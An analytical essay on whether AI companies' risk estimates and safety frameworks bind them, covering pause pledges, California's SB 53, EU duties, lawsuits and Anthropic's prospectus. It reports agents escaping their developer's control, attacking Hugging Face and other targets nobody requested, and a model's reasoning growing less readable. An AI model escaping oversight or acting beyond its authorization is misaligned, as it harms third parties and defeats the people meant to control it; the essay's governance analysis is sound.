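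In September 2026 the company launched the DeepMind Institute, which Legg and Hassabis lead with the Google executive James Manyika, to study how society should handle AGI. Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, who also worked on the 2025 paper, wrote one of its first three essays. According to 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), they saw a worrying decline in how openly OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows its reasoning, since readable reasoning lets people check what a model is doing. They thought competition could weaken companies' incentive to fix the decline and that regulation could help. They also thought companies could keep building more capable models if they designed them to be transparent.

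The only probability in press accounts of the launch is Legg's 50% chance of "minimal" AGI by 2028, which CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports* also carried. It is an estimate of when AGI will arrive, not of catastrophic risk. Asked the title question of NDTV Profit's *Can AI Drive Humanity To Extinction?*, Lila Ibrahim, the company's chief operating officer, replied, "Are there risks in any technology? Yes", and pointed to the safety framework. In that answer she treats AI like any other technology, whereas her colleagues' case for precaution depends on AGI being one of the few technologies that could do so much harm that waiting to learn from mistakes would be unacceptable.

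## What makes a statement a commitment

When asked about extinction, Lila Ibrahim pointed to Google DeepMind's safety framework. Her answer is reassuring only if the framework commits the company to doing something.

A company or executive talking about danger can assert a fact, give an estimate, announce an intention or make a promise. "Our model passed the test" is false if the model failed. "I think the risk is 25%" may be a bad estimate, but no single outcome can prove it wrong. "We plan to publish in March" can be honest even if nothing appears in March, because the company is free to change its plans. A company that says "We promise to publish in March" gives up that freedom, so it breaks its word if it publishes in April.

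The philosopher J. L. Austin observed in *How to Do Things with Words*, a set of lectures published in 1962, that people perform some acts by speaking. Someone who says "I promise" is making a promise, not reporting one. John Searle later set out what a promise requires. The speaker must be talking about their own future act, and must intend the words to create an obligation. The listener must want the act, and it must not be obvious that the speaker would do it anyway. Searle also noted that an assertion is supposed to match the world, while someone who makes a promise is supposed to change the world to match the words. An estimate is a kind of assertion, so a chief executive who gives a probability is describing the world, not committing to change it.

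### Five tests

A mortgage is a promise that a stranger can rely on. The borrower has to pay a fixed sum on the first of every month, and the bank can demand it. A borrower who stops paying loses the house, and can't rewrite the terms alone. This suggests five questions to ask about any promise:

- Does it name a definite act?
- Does it have a trigger that outsiders can check?
- Is there someone who can claim the act as their due?
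- Does breaking it cost the speaker anything?
- Does anything stop the speaker from revoking it?

A statement can fail several of these tests and still be a promise, as when someone promises to help a friend move house. The tests measure how far people who don't know the speaker can rely on the statement, and most people don't know the people who speak for an AI company.

### Anthropic's pause pledge

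Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 was the best known promise in the field. It defined levels of AI capability and the protections each would require, and it committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if the company couldn't put those protections in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. The October 2024 revision still described a "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

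The pledge named a definite act. Its trigger was harder for outsiders to check, because Anthropic ran most of the tests itself, but the policy was specific enough for the company to catch itself breaking it. In the October 2024 entry of the policy's version log (Anthropic, 2026), the company admitted a trivial lapse: it had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. Anthropic then extended the interval to six months, arguing that the shorter one led to rushed testing. That may well be true, but the change also shows that the company could loosen the promise after breaking it.

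Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the general pledge to pause. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which are stricter. It wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the July revision, explains that the overall risk depends on every developer, and that if one paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

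That argument has some force, since a pause by one of several equally advanced companies might reduce the total risk only slightly. But people want a promise for the time when it becomes hard to keep, and a pause was always going to be hardest with rivals close behind. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen" and said it wanted to prepare for it. It deserves credit for announcing the change in advance instead of quietly ignoring the pledge later, but it withdrew the promise before anyone could see whether it would keep it.

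Anthropic's remaining promises to delay are in an appendix on competitors, which has been part of the policy since *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). They apply only to "highly capable" models. Anthropic would count a model as highly capable if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubled in speed and the automation of research were plausibly a substantial cause. In Anthropic's example, better algorithms and more computers together normally bring a ninefold gain in a year, so doubling the speed would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). In July 2026 Anthropic added that steady or slowing progress would not cross the threshold, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI's help.

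Anthropic "will delay AI development and deployment as needed" if it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but the promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their protections, and will delay until it can. If a competitor has a better safety measure that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match it but "will not necessarily delay".

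Neither promise to delay covers a close race against a careless competitor, or one in which Anthropic can't tell how careful the others are. In cases its commitments don't cover, Anthropic wrote only that it "would strongly consider pausing". Yet it gave a close race against careless competitors as its reason for rewriting the policy. OpenAI's Charter has nearly the same gap, because OpenAI promises there to stop competing only when another project is ahead.

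The firmest promises in version 3.4 are about disclosure. Anthropic will publish a Risk Report, its assessment of the dangers from its models, every three to six months. It will show the unredacted text to at least 200 employees and publish any change to the policy by the day the change takes effect. Anyone can check the publication dates. The policy also provides for outside reviewers, whom the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve and who can assess the reasoning in the reports. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined Anthropic's argument from February 2026 that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion", METR wrote in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. Such a review could embarrass Anthropic, but nothing in the policy obliges the company to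 change course because of it.

Anthropic can revoke any of this fairly easily. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. Anthropic revised version 3.0 four times in under five months. One revision strengthened the policy by giving the Trust its power over the choice of reviewers. Another, made after readers pointed out unclear wording, clarified that the company remains free to pause even when the policy doesn't require it.

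### OpenAI's order to halt

Under the first version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI (2023) would score each model's risk on a four-step scale from "low" to "critical", after taking safeguards into account. Only models that scored "medium" or below "can be deployed", and only those that scored "high" or below "can be developed further".

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced the scores with two levels of ability, High and Critical, in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. Before release, a model at the High level needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A model at the Critical level needs them during development too. Until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, the framework instructs it to "halt further development".

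OpenAI's three-word instruction to halt is the bluntest in any of the three companies' frameworks because it contains no "may" or "expect to". But the halt lasts only until OpenAI has written its own standard for Critical safeguards. After that, its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, judges whether the safeguards are sufficient, and senior leadership can reject the group's advice.

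Some of the triggers are specific. One test for Critical self-improvement is whether a model lets OpenAI achieve a generational improvement, such as the step from its model o1 to its successor o3, in a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024, and sustain that pace for several months. Outsiders can't run this test because the evidence is inside the company. OpenAI also wrote that "we expect to further update this Preparedness Framework" before any of its models becomes Critical. This is a forecast, so if a model became Critical without an update, OpenAI would have been wrong but would not have broken a promise.

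The change between the two versions shows that little protects the rules from revision. In 2023 OpenAI tracked persuasion as a category of catastrophic risk. A model that could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest counted as Critical, so OpenAI could not have developed it further unless safeguards lowered its score. In 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework, arguing that the problem needs solutions across society and doesn't fit its definition of severe harm. There may be good reasons for that, but OpenAI removed this limit in an ordinary update. The 2023 version also repeated the Charter's claim that OpenAI's primary fiduciary duty is to humanity, which came close to naming someone who could hold OpenAI to its promise. The 2025 version opens with the company's mission instead.

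OpenAI also says it "could adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, OpenAI must acknowledge it publicly, and OpenAI's safeguards must stay more protective than the other developer's. Public acknowledgment is the easiest of these conditions to check, but only if OpenAI admits that it has made an adjustment.

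### Google DeepMind's "may"

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in May 2024, uses Critical Capability Levels, thresholds at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection. In the first version, Google DeepMind wrote that it "would" put deployment or development on hold, or add further safety procedures, if a model came too close to a threshold before protections were ready. In the February 2025 version, it wrote that its response "may" involve putting work on hold. The company could keep to the later wording whether or not it stopped work.

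Google DeepMind also wrote in the 2025 version that whether it follows its procedures may depend on whether other companies adopt similar ones. A September 2025 revision covered more dangers, including models that manipulate people on a large scale, and extended safety reviews to some uses of models inside the company, but it doesn't seem to have changed the "may" back to "would".

The table compares the wording at the points where each company might have to stop.

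| Framework | Condition | What the company would do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Protections not ready for the next level | Pause development and deployment |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Highly capable model and a clear lead | "will delay" |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Close race with a careless competitor | "would strongly consider pausing" |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Risk still "critical" after safeguards | No further development |
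| OpenAI, 2025 | Critical ability and no standard for safeguards | "halt further development" |
| OpenAI, 2025 | A competitor releases a dangerous model without safeguards | "could adjust" its own safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | Threshold near and protections not ready | "would" put work on hold or add procedures |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Available protections may not be enough | "may" put work on hold |

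None of the frameworks names a person or body outside the company that is entitled to demand a pause. Apart from any legal consequences, a company that broke its rules would mainly damage its reputation and perhaps lose some staff. All three companies also now make some of their precautions depend on what their competitors do. To that extent, they could all race, each citing the others' behavior, without any of them breaking a promise.

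### Why a probability commits nobody

An executive's personal figure fails all five tests. When Amodei said 25%, he named no act that a condition could trigger or that anyone could claim from him. He could withdraw the number whenever he liked. He later returned to a range and then stopped giving figures, and nobody accused him of breaking his word. Forecasters should be free to revise their estimates, though the same freedom would weaken a promise.

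There is a serious argument that this lets executives off too lightly, because a person who believes something terrible may be under a duty whether or not they have promised anything. It goes like this:

1. The executive sincerely believes there is a 25% chance that AI ends in disaster.
2. The executive's company adds to that risk, and the executive could stop it from doing so.
3. Anyone who can remove a serious risk to other people at a bearable cost must do so.
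4. So the executive must stop the company, or at least slow it down.

The premise that the belief is sincere is the easiest to defend. Amodei gave similar figures for almost three years, so they are unlikely to be a slip of the tongue. His answer on a conference stage was informal, though, and he has since said he dislikes putting it that way.

The premise that the company adds to the risk is much more doubtful. Amodei's figure is the risk with Anthropic operating, but his duty depends on how much the risk would change if Anthropic stopped. If it would rise from 25% to 26%, the principle in the third step requires him to continue. If it would fall to 24%, and the disaster would kill everyone, stopping would save 80 million lives on average, which is 1% of eight billion people. So the argument depends on whether a small change in risk would be an increase or a decrease, and nobody knows how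 to measure it. Amodei has said that Anthropic's work lowers the risk, and he may be right, but he also has the most to lose from concluding otherwise.

Stopping would also delay the benefits of AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Many people would die during a long delay. The usual reply is that extinction would prevent those cures altogether, whereas a delay would only postpone them, and that the people who would bear the risk never agreed to it. Amodei partly accepts this reply, arguing in the same essay that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. But he wants the whole industry to slow down together, which is different from asking Anthropic to stop alone.

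Even if every premise holds, it follows only that the executive has a duty, not that he made a commitment by giving the figure. A chief executive who privately put the risk at 25% and never mentioned it would have the same duty. Saying it aloud does matter, because he can't later claim that he didn't know about the risk.

### A company pledge in a personal essay

*We Must Pace the Frontier*, which Amodei published on his own website on 12 September 2026, is a harder case because it contains all four kinds of statement. He reported as fact that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that no one asked them to attack. He estimated that in 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet using a network of hijacked computers. He said he intended to redouble Anthropic's safety work. After proposing that every leading AI company give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like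 access", he promised, "Anthropic is unilaterally committing to this step now."

That sentence appears in a personal essay, but it is about the company and was written by someone with the authority to speak for it. It names a definite act and applies immediately, so it needs no trigger. Outsiders can check whether the evaluators have arrived, although "employee-like" leaves room for argument about what they should see. The pledge does less well on the remaining tests, because it gives no one a right to the access and sets no penalty for withdrawing it. The headline *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) made the pledge sound firmer than it was, because "ongoing" access can end.

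The essay's main demand, that "we must slow the pace" at which AI models improve, is not a commitment. Amodei gave no specific limit or date, and said that limiting the pace would need coordination across the industry and, in some forms, government support. Anthropic promised to let outsiders watch it, but did not promise to slow down on its own.

Anthropic acted on the pledge about a month later. It said in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems broadly comparable to what Anthropic's own risk assessors have, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish its findings without approval. Anthropic can ask it to remove only limited kinds of information, such as customer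 data and some details of how its models work, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, wrote that Anthropic wouldn't be able to silence the evaluators. This is fair for METR, but METR is so far the only evaluator in the top tier of a three-tier system. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, organisations in the bottom tier, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, make narrower assessments and need Anthropic's permission to publish them.

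Altman made OpenAI's commitment in a shorter text on the day of Amodei's essay. He called employee-like access for independent evaluators "a great idea", said OpenAI would do the same and promised more information soon, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*. OpenAI's pilot with four outside organisations followed on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz praised the choice of partners but concluded that the pilot did not meet Altman's commitment. He noticed that OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that six technology companies signed in September, and did not mention Altman's pledge.

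The accord asks companies to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators, which a limited pilot can satisfy. Altman went much further by promising employee-like access. OpenAI can therefore cite the accord to say it has kept its word while leaving open whether it will keep Altman's promise. Google also signed the accord but doesn't seem to have promised employee-like access.

Mowshowitz was less satisfied with Anthropic by December. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he wrote that the commitment had "not entirely survived contact with reality" at either company, because real employee-like access would expose trade secrets and is expensive and annoying to provide. He is only one critic, and METR is better placed to say how much its staff can see. But the two pledges have already been more useful than any probability estimate in one respect, because people can argue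 about whether the companies have kept them.

Amodei went further in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which proposed laws that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, limit the speed of recursive self-improvement and pace the development of the most advanced AI. He also said that Anthropic had taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily, "steps which we hope to formalize over time". The word "hope" makes this an intention rather than a commitment. A law would bind Anthropic in a way its own policies can't, because the company couldn't repeal it. Amodei seems to accept this, since Mowshowitz quotes him as writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

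The November essay also has a bracketed sentence that comes close to accepting the duty to act. Amodei wrote that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Stopping is a definite and enormous act, but the trigger is a change of mind inside Anthropic, which outsiders can't observe, and he didn't say what evidence would cause it. Mowshowitz objected that he saw no explanation of why Amodei thinks Anthropic would notice if safe AI were impossible. Anthropic's own post on the three scenarios strengthens that objection, because the company warned there that the worst scenarios might look like the best ones until very powerful systems exist.

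### An estimate without a rule, and a rule without an estimate

A hypothetical AI company, Alder, publishes an official estimate of a 20% chance that AI kills most people by 2050, but no rules about its own conduct. Another, Birch, publishes no estimate but promises to stop training within a day if an independent laboratory finds that its newest model can copy itself onto other computers and resist removal. The laboratory publishes its results, and Birch can't change the rule without a year's notice.

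An outsider learns from Alder that a well-informed company is very worried, and can compare its figure with other forecasts and with what Alder does. But the outsider can't use the figure to predict what Alder will do. Alder might stop building AI tomorrow, or build it faster because it thinks any competitor would be more dangerous.

Birch tells the outsider what it will do in one situation, but almost nothing about how worried it is. Like OpenAI's policy of operating as if the risks are existential, the rule makes sense at any risk above some threshold, which could be tiny. Birch might put the total risk at 20% or 0.01%. It might also think its model will never be able to copy itself, in which case the promise would not restrict it. So a rule is more informative when the company is likely to have to obey it.

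Alder's figure would be more useful to a legislator deciding whether AI needs regulating at all, because it bears directly on the size of the problem. But the legislator could also ask other forecasters how likely a disaster is, whereas a promise that Birch will stop can come only from Birch.

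## What courts and statutes make of these statements

In 2024 Elon Musk sued OpenAI, which he co-founded, along with Altman and Brockman, to hold them to the company's founding promises. He claimed that they had abandoned the charitable purpose he had funded and enriched themselves. He had given OpenAI $38 million, according to IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026), or about $44 million, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*. The trial opened in Oakland, California, on 27 April 2026 and lasted three weeks.

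Most of what a company writes about its principles gives nobody a right to sue. A promise generally becomes a contract only if the other side gives something in return, and the readers of OpenAI's Charter gave nothing for it. Donors are in a stronger position, because a charity that accepts money for a particular purpose has to use it for that purpose. As a donor, Musk therefore mainly claimed breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, which means unfairly keeping a gain. He wanted $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and a reversal of the 2025 restructuring, according to The Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits*. OpenAI's lawyers replied that there was no binding agreement to remain a pure nonprofit, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat* (2026).

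The court ruled entirely against Musk because he had sued too late, so it never decided whether OpenAI's founders had made him an enforceable promise. He had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. He sued in August 2024, so his claims were too late if he knew, or should have known, about the harm before August 2021 and August 2022 respectively. The nine jurors took less than two hours to agree unanimously that he had waited too long. Their verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it at once and said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for it, according to Michigan Public (2026). Musk called the result a technicality.

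The Charter would not have helped Musk much. OpenAI published it in April 2018, after he had made most of his donations, so it can hardly have prompted them. Its promises are also made to humanity, and members of the public usually can't sue a charity for neglecting its purpose. In California, the attorney general is mainly responsible for bringing such cases.

Musk vowed to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, but in July 2026 IBTimes Australia still reported only the vow, not a filed appeal. The Ninth Circuit appeal in its headline is in a separate case, in which Musk's company xAI accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets about data centres.

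### Promises to an attorney general

OpenAI has made some promises that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, can enforce. In October 2025, after a year and a half of investigation and negotiation, he announced that he had won concessions on the company's restructuring, under which it would use its charitable assets for their intended purpose, prioritize safety and stay in the state, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), summarizing a Politico article, describes the agreement as binding and reports that it requires an internal committee to review each model's safety and security.

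The Charter's duty to humanity has no such enforcer outside the company. But even with an outside enforcer, a promise to prioritize safety is hard to enforce, because OpenAI could defend almost any decision as a balance between safety and another goal. It is easier to check whether the committee reviewed a model.

### California's law on catastrophic risk

California has also given legal force to documents that companies used to write voluntarily. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its strictest duties fall on those that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

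Under the law, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done at least one of these things in the incident:

- given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
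- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would count as murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

An earlier draft of the bill set the threshold at more than 100 casualties, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*.

The definition sets exact thresholds for harm but none for probability, so lawyers could argue about whether a 1% chance of 60 deaths is "material". It also excludes much of what frightens AI executives. A gradual handover of power to AI would not count if there were no single incident. A war that AI provokes between two governments might not count either, unless a model itself did one of the listed things. But the definition does include events that few people would call doom, such as a cyberattack by an unsupervised model that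 caused $2 billion in damage and hurt nobody.

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework for catastrophic risk. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors and responds to incidents. The legislature let companies choose the content of their own rules, but a company that breaks them can now face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

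OpenAI used to risk only its reputation if it ignored its own instruction to "halt further development". If its Preparedness Framework is the one it relies on under SB 53, ignoring that instruction would now break the law. Google DeepMind says only that its response "may" involve putting work on hold, which is nearly impossible to violate, so the law adds little. A company can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

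The law does not make every safety policy binding. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for California in December 2025 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Two months later it withdrew its pledge to pause, which was part of the voluntary policy.

According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), only the attorney general can seek the penalties, and the act doesn't let people harmed by a violation sue over it. A California State Assembly analysis shows that legislators cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million while the bill was under consideration. The new maximum is about 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that could face it. A single penalty would have little financial effect on a larger company, though the company might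 care a good deal about a court finding that it had lied about safety.

### Whether the ban on false statements reaches a probability

SB 53 also forbids a developer to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its frontier models or about how it manages that risk. A large developer must also not mislead people about whether it follows its framework. The ban does not cover a statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances.

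Amodei repeated his range of 10% to 25% in June 2026, after the law took effect. The ban applies to developers, not to their employees, but a company can only speak through people, and a court could well treat a chief executive who is answering questions about his company's models as speaking for the company. Anthropic could therefore be responsible for his estimate even if it is a personal belief. The argument for treating Evan Hubinger's statement as Anthropic's is weaker, because he runs a research team rather than the company and wrote "I personally".

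A bigger obstacle is that Amodei was estimating the chance that AI built by anyone causes civilization to collapse, while the ban is about risk from a developer's own models. No single outcome could show that his figure was false, so the attorney general would probably have to prove that he didn't believe it or had no reasonable basis for it.

The table applies the same reasoning to four statements. None of these is a court's finding.

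| Statement | Is it about the company's own models? | What would make it false or misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's 10% to 25% for the collapse of civilization | Only in part | Proof that he didn't believe it, or had no basis for it |
| Lila Ibrahim's "Are there risks in any technology? Yes" | Not specifically | Almost nothing, since it is true |
| Anthropic's claim that the risk from its models automating research was very low | Yes | Internal evidence that pointed the other way |
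| An invented claim: "We watch our most dangerous tests at all times" | Yes | Records of a test that nobody watched |

So a company's reassuring statement about its own model is more open to legal challenge than its chief executive's frightening figure for AI in general. Even then, a case would be hard to make. METR criticized Anthropic's "very low" risk claim, but a badly supported conclusion can still be true. The attorney general would have to show that the claim was false or misleading, and Anthropic could answer that it was honest and reasonable.

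A probability figure about the company's own products would carry the same legal risk. For example, a chief executive might say there is less than a 1% chance that the company's new model will cause a catastrophe, as California defines it, when the company's own analysts have told him 10%. The ban would apply to that statement much more directly than to anything Amodei has said about p(doom). In principle, it would also apply to a company that exaggerated the danger to make its model look impressive.

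The evidence in such a case would be inside the company, as would the evidence for Coxon's claim that executives express more fear in private. SB 53 helps a little by barring developers from punishing a "covered employee" who tells the attorney general about a violation the employee has reasonable cause to believe happened. The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Hubinger's team might qualify, but a researcher in pretraining, as Coxon was, might not.

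Developers can't avoid the ban by keeping quiet, because a large developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results before or when it releases a new frontier model. But the law doesn't require a probability, so the developer can state the results in words.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is the other state law that bears on such statements. The 2025 drafts of both RAISE and SB 53 included bans on false or misleading statements, according to MultiState. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can also act against companies that deceive the public. Reuters reported in September 2026 that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI laboratories, but the agency doesn't seem to have announced that the inquiry covers their statements about catastrophic risk.

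### When a company's warnings become evidence

On 16 November 2026 California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face. The title page of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two laws older than SB 53. They are the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and a law on public nuisance, a legal term for something that endangers or obstructs a whole community. The Unfair Competition Law allows a plaintiff to rely on violations of other laws, so SB 53 could still matter in the case.

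Bonta argues that OpenAI misled the public by saying it ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight. He alleges that in the weeks before the attack, the company missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. He also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. According to the complaint, OpenAI has told his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

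OpenAI's warnings are also part of the case against it. Bonta points out that OpenAI has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, and he argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because the company knew its models were dangerous. He also quotes current and former employees who wrote of a "meaningful risk" that rapid progress leads to an irreversible loss of control. None of those warnings was a commitment, but they could help prove what OpenAI knew. A chief executive's probability figure could serve the same purpose in another case, because a company would find it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen a disaster if its leader had publicly put the odds at one in four.

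OpenAI says every major AI laboratory has faced the same challenge and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since July, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). This response is a reasonable complaint about being singled out, but it doesn't answer the charge that OpenAI's earlier assurances were misleading. The court has not yet tested the allegations.

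The Hugging Face attack also shows how narrow SB 53 is. It doesn't seem to have injured anyone, so OpenAI would probably have had to report it as a critical safety incident only if its models had deceived the company to get around its controls in a way that showed materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law by requiring developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could breach another organisation's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

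Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026, accusing both of ignoring safety warnings, according to SiliconANGLE's *Florida AG sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). The case is about harm to ChatGPT's users, especially children, rather than extinction.

### The estimates Europe asks for

The European Union goes further than California by having a procedure in which companies estimate how likely the harm is. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how the makers of the most advanced models can meet their safety duties under the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025. The people who led the drafting call it "a voluntary tool" in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, but the duties are compulsory, so a company that doesn't sign has to show that it meets them in some other way.

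The duties concern systemic risks, roughly the large-scale harms that the most capable models could cause across the EU. The risks the code names include loss of control over a model, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A signatory works out scenarios for each risk, tests the model, then estimates "the probability and severity of every identified systemic risk", as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, puts it.

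The code lets signatories express the estimate as a score, a matrix or a probability distribution, in numbers or in words. One company could give a percentage range for the probability of loss of control and a range in euros for the damage, while another could call the probability "unlikely" and the impact "high". Both would be estimating a probability, but only the first would give the regulator a figure to compare with other companies' estimates.

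Signatories must also decide in advance what level of risk they will accept. Google DeepMind's 2025 paper left such judgments to society, but under the code Google must write down its own criteria for acceptable systemic risk, which regulators can question.

Even a precise answer would be much narrower than p(doom), because it would cover one model and one kind of harm at a time. Suppose a company estimates a 0.1% chance of a catastrophic loss of control for each of ten successive models. If the risks are independent, the total is

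1 − 0.999¹⁰ ≈ 1%

That excludes the company's later, more capable models, other developers' models and all other kinds of harm. Amodei could therefore sign such reports and still believe that the chance of disaster is 25%.

The estimates go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the largest models. Signatories send it a Safety and Security Model Report before putting a model on the market, according to the law firm BCLP. The code calls for them to publish only a summary, and only if needed to assess or reduce the risk. They can leave out commercial secrets and anything that would weaken their safeguards.

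California also keeps some assessments confidential. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The law exempts those assessments from public records requests. From 2027, the office will publish an annual report on safety incidents, using only anonymous, combined information.

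A company may have given European officials a numerical estimate of the chance that people lose control of one of its models, while telling the public only that the risk is low. It may instead have described the risk to the officials only in words such as "low". The AI Office would know which, but its staff must not disclose companies' confidential information.

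## What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic published a list of its risks on 26 October 2026, when it filed a registration statement on Form S-1 with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. The prospectus makes up most of that form. A company that wants to sell shares to the public in the United States has to publish its risks, and investors who lose money can sue over what it left out.

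### What risk factors are for

SEC rules require a company to describe the material factors that make its shares a risky investment, and discourage warnings that could apply to any business. They don't require the company to estimate how likely each risk is. The SEC also doesn't vouch for what companies write in these filings. Anthropic had to state on the cover of its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that the SEC had not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus".

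Companies keep a prospectus honest mainly because they fear lawsuits. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if the registration statement misstated a material fact or left out a fact needed to keep the rest from misleading readers. They can sue the company, everyone who signed the document, all the directors and the banks that sold the shares, and they don't have to show that anyone meant to deceive them. Directors and banks can avoid liability by proving that they investigated carefully and had good reason to believe the text, but the company has no such defence.

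When the sale closed on 20 November, Anthropic (2026) reported that buyers had bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each. If an omission came to light and the price fell to $50, buyers at the offering price could claim up to $33 a share, or about $37 billion in all. Section 11 caps their claims at the full offering price, about $93.5 billion in all.

"Material" means roughly that a reasonable investor would consider the fact important. For events that may never happen, the Supreme Court held in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that this depends on the probability of the event and its size together. At the offering price Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion, so a 1% chance of an event that wipes out the company is an expected loss of

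0.01 × $1.1 trillion = $11 billion

Anthropic's lawyers therefore couldn't ignore probability altogether. But they had good reason to warn of remote dangers as well as real ones, because a warning takes up only a paragraph and leaving out a real danger could cost billions.

### Why lawyers write "could"

Under a 1995 US law, investors generally can't sue a listed company over a forecast that turns out wrong if the company labelled it as a forecast and gave meaningful warnings with it. This safe harbour for forward-looking statements doesn't cover initial public offerings, so Anthropic couldn't rely on it for its prospectus.

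It could rely on "bespeaks caution", an older doctrine that judges developed, under which specific warnings can keep an optimistic forecast from being misleading. This gives a company a reason to list every danger it can think of, for its own legal protection as well as to inform investors.

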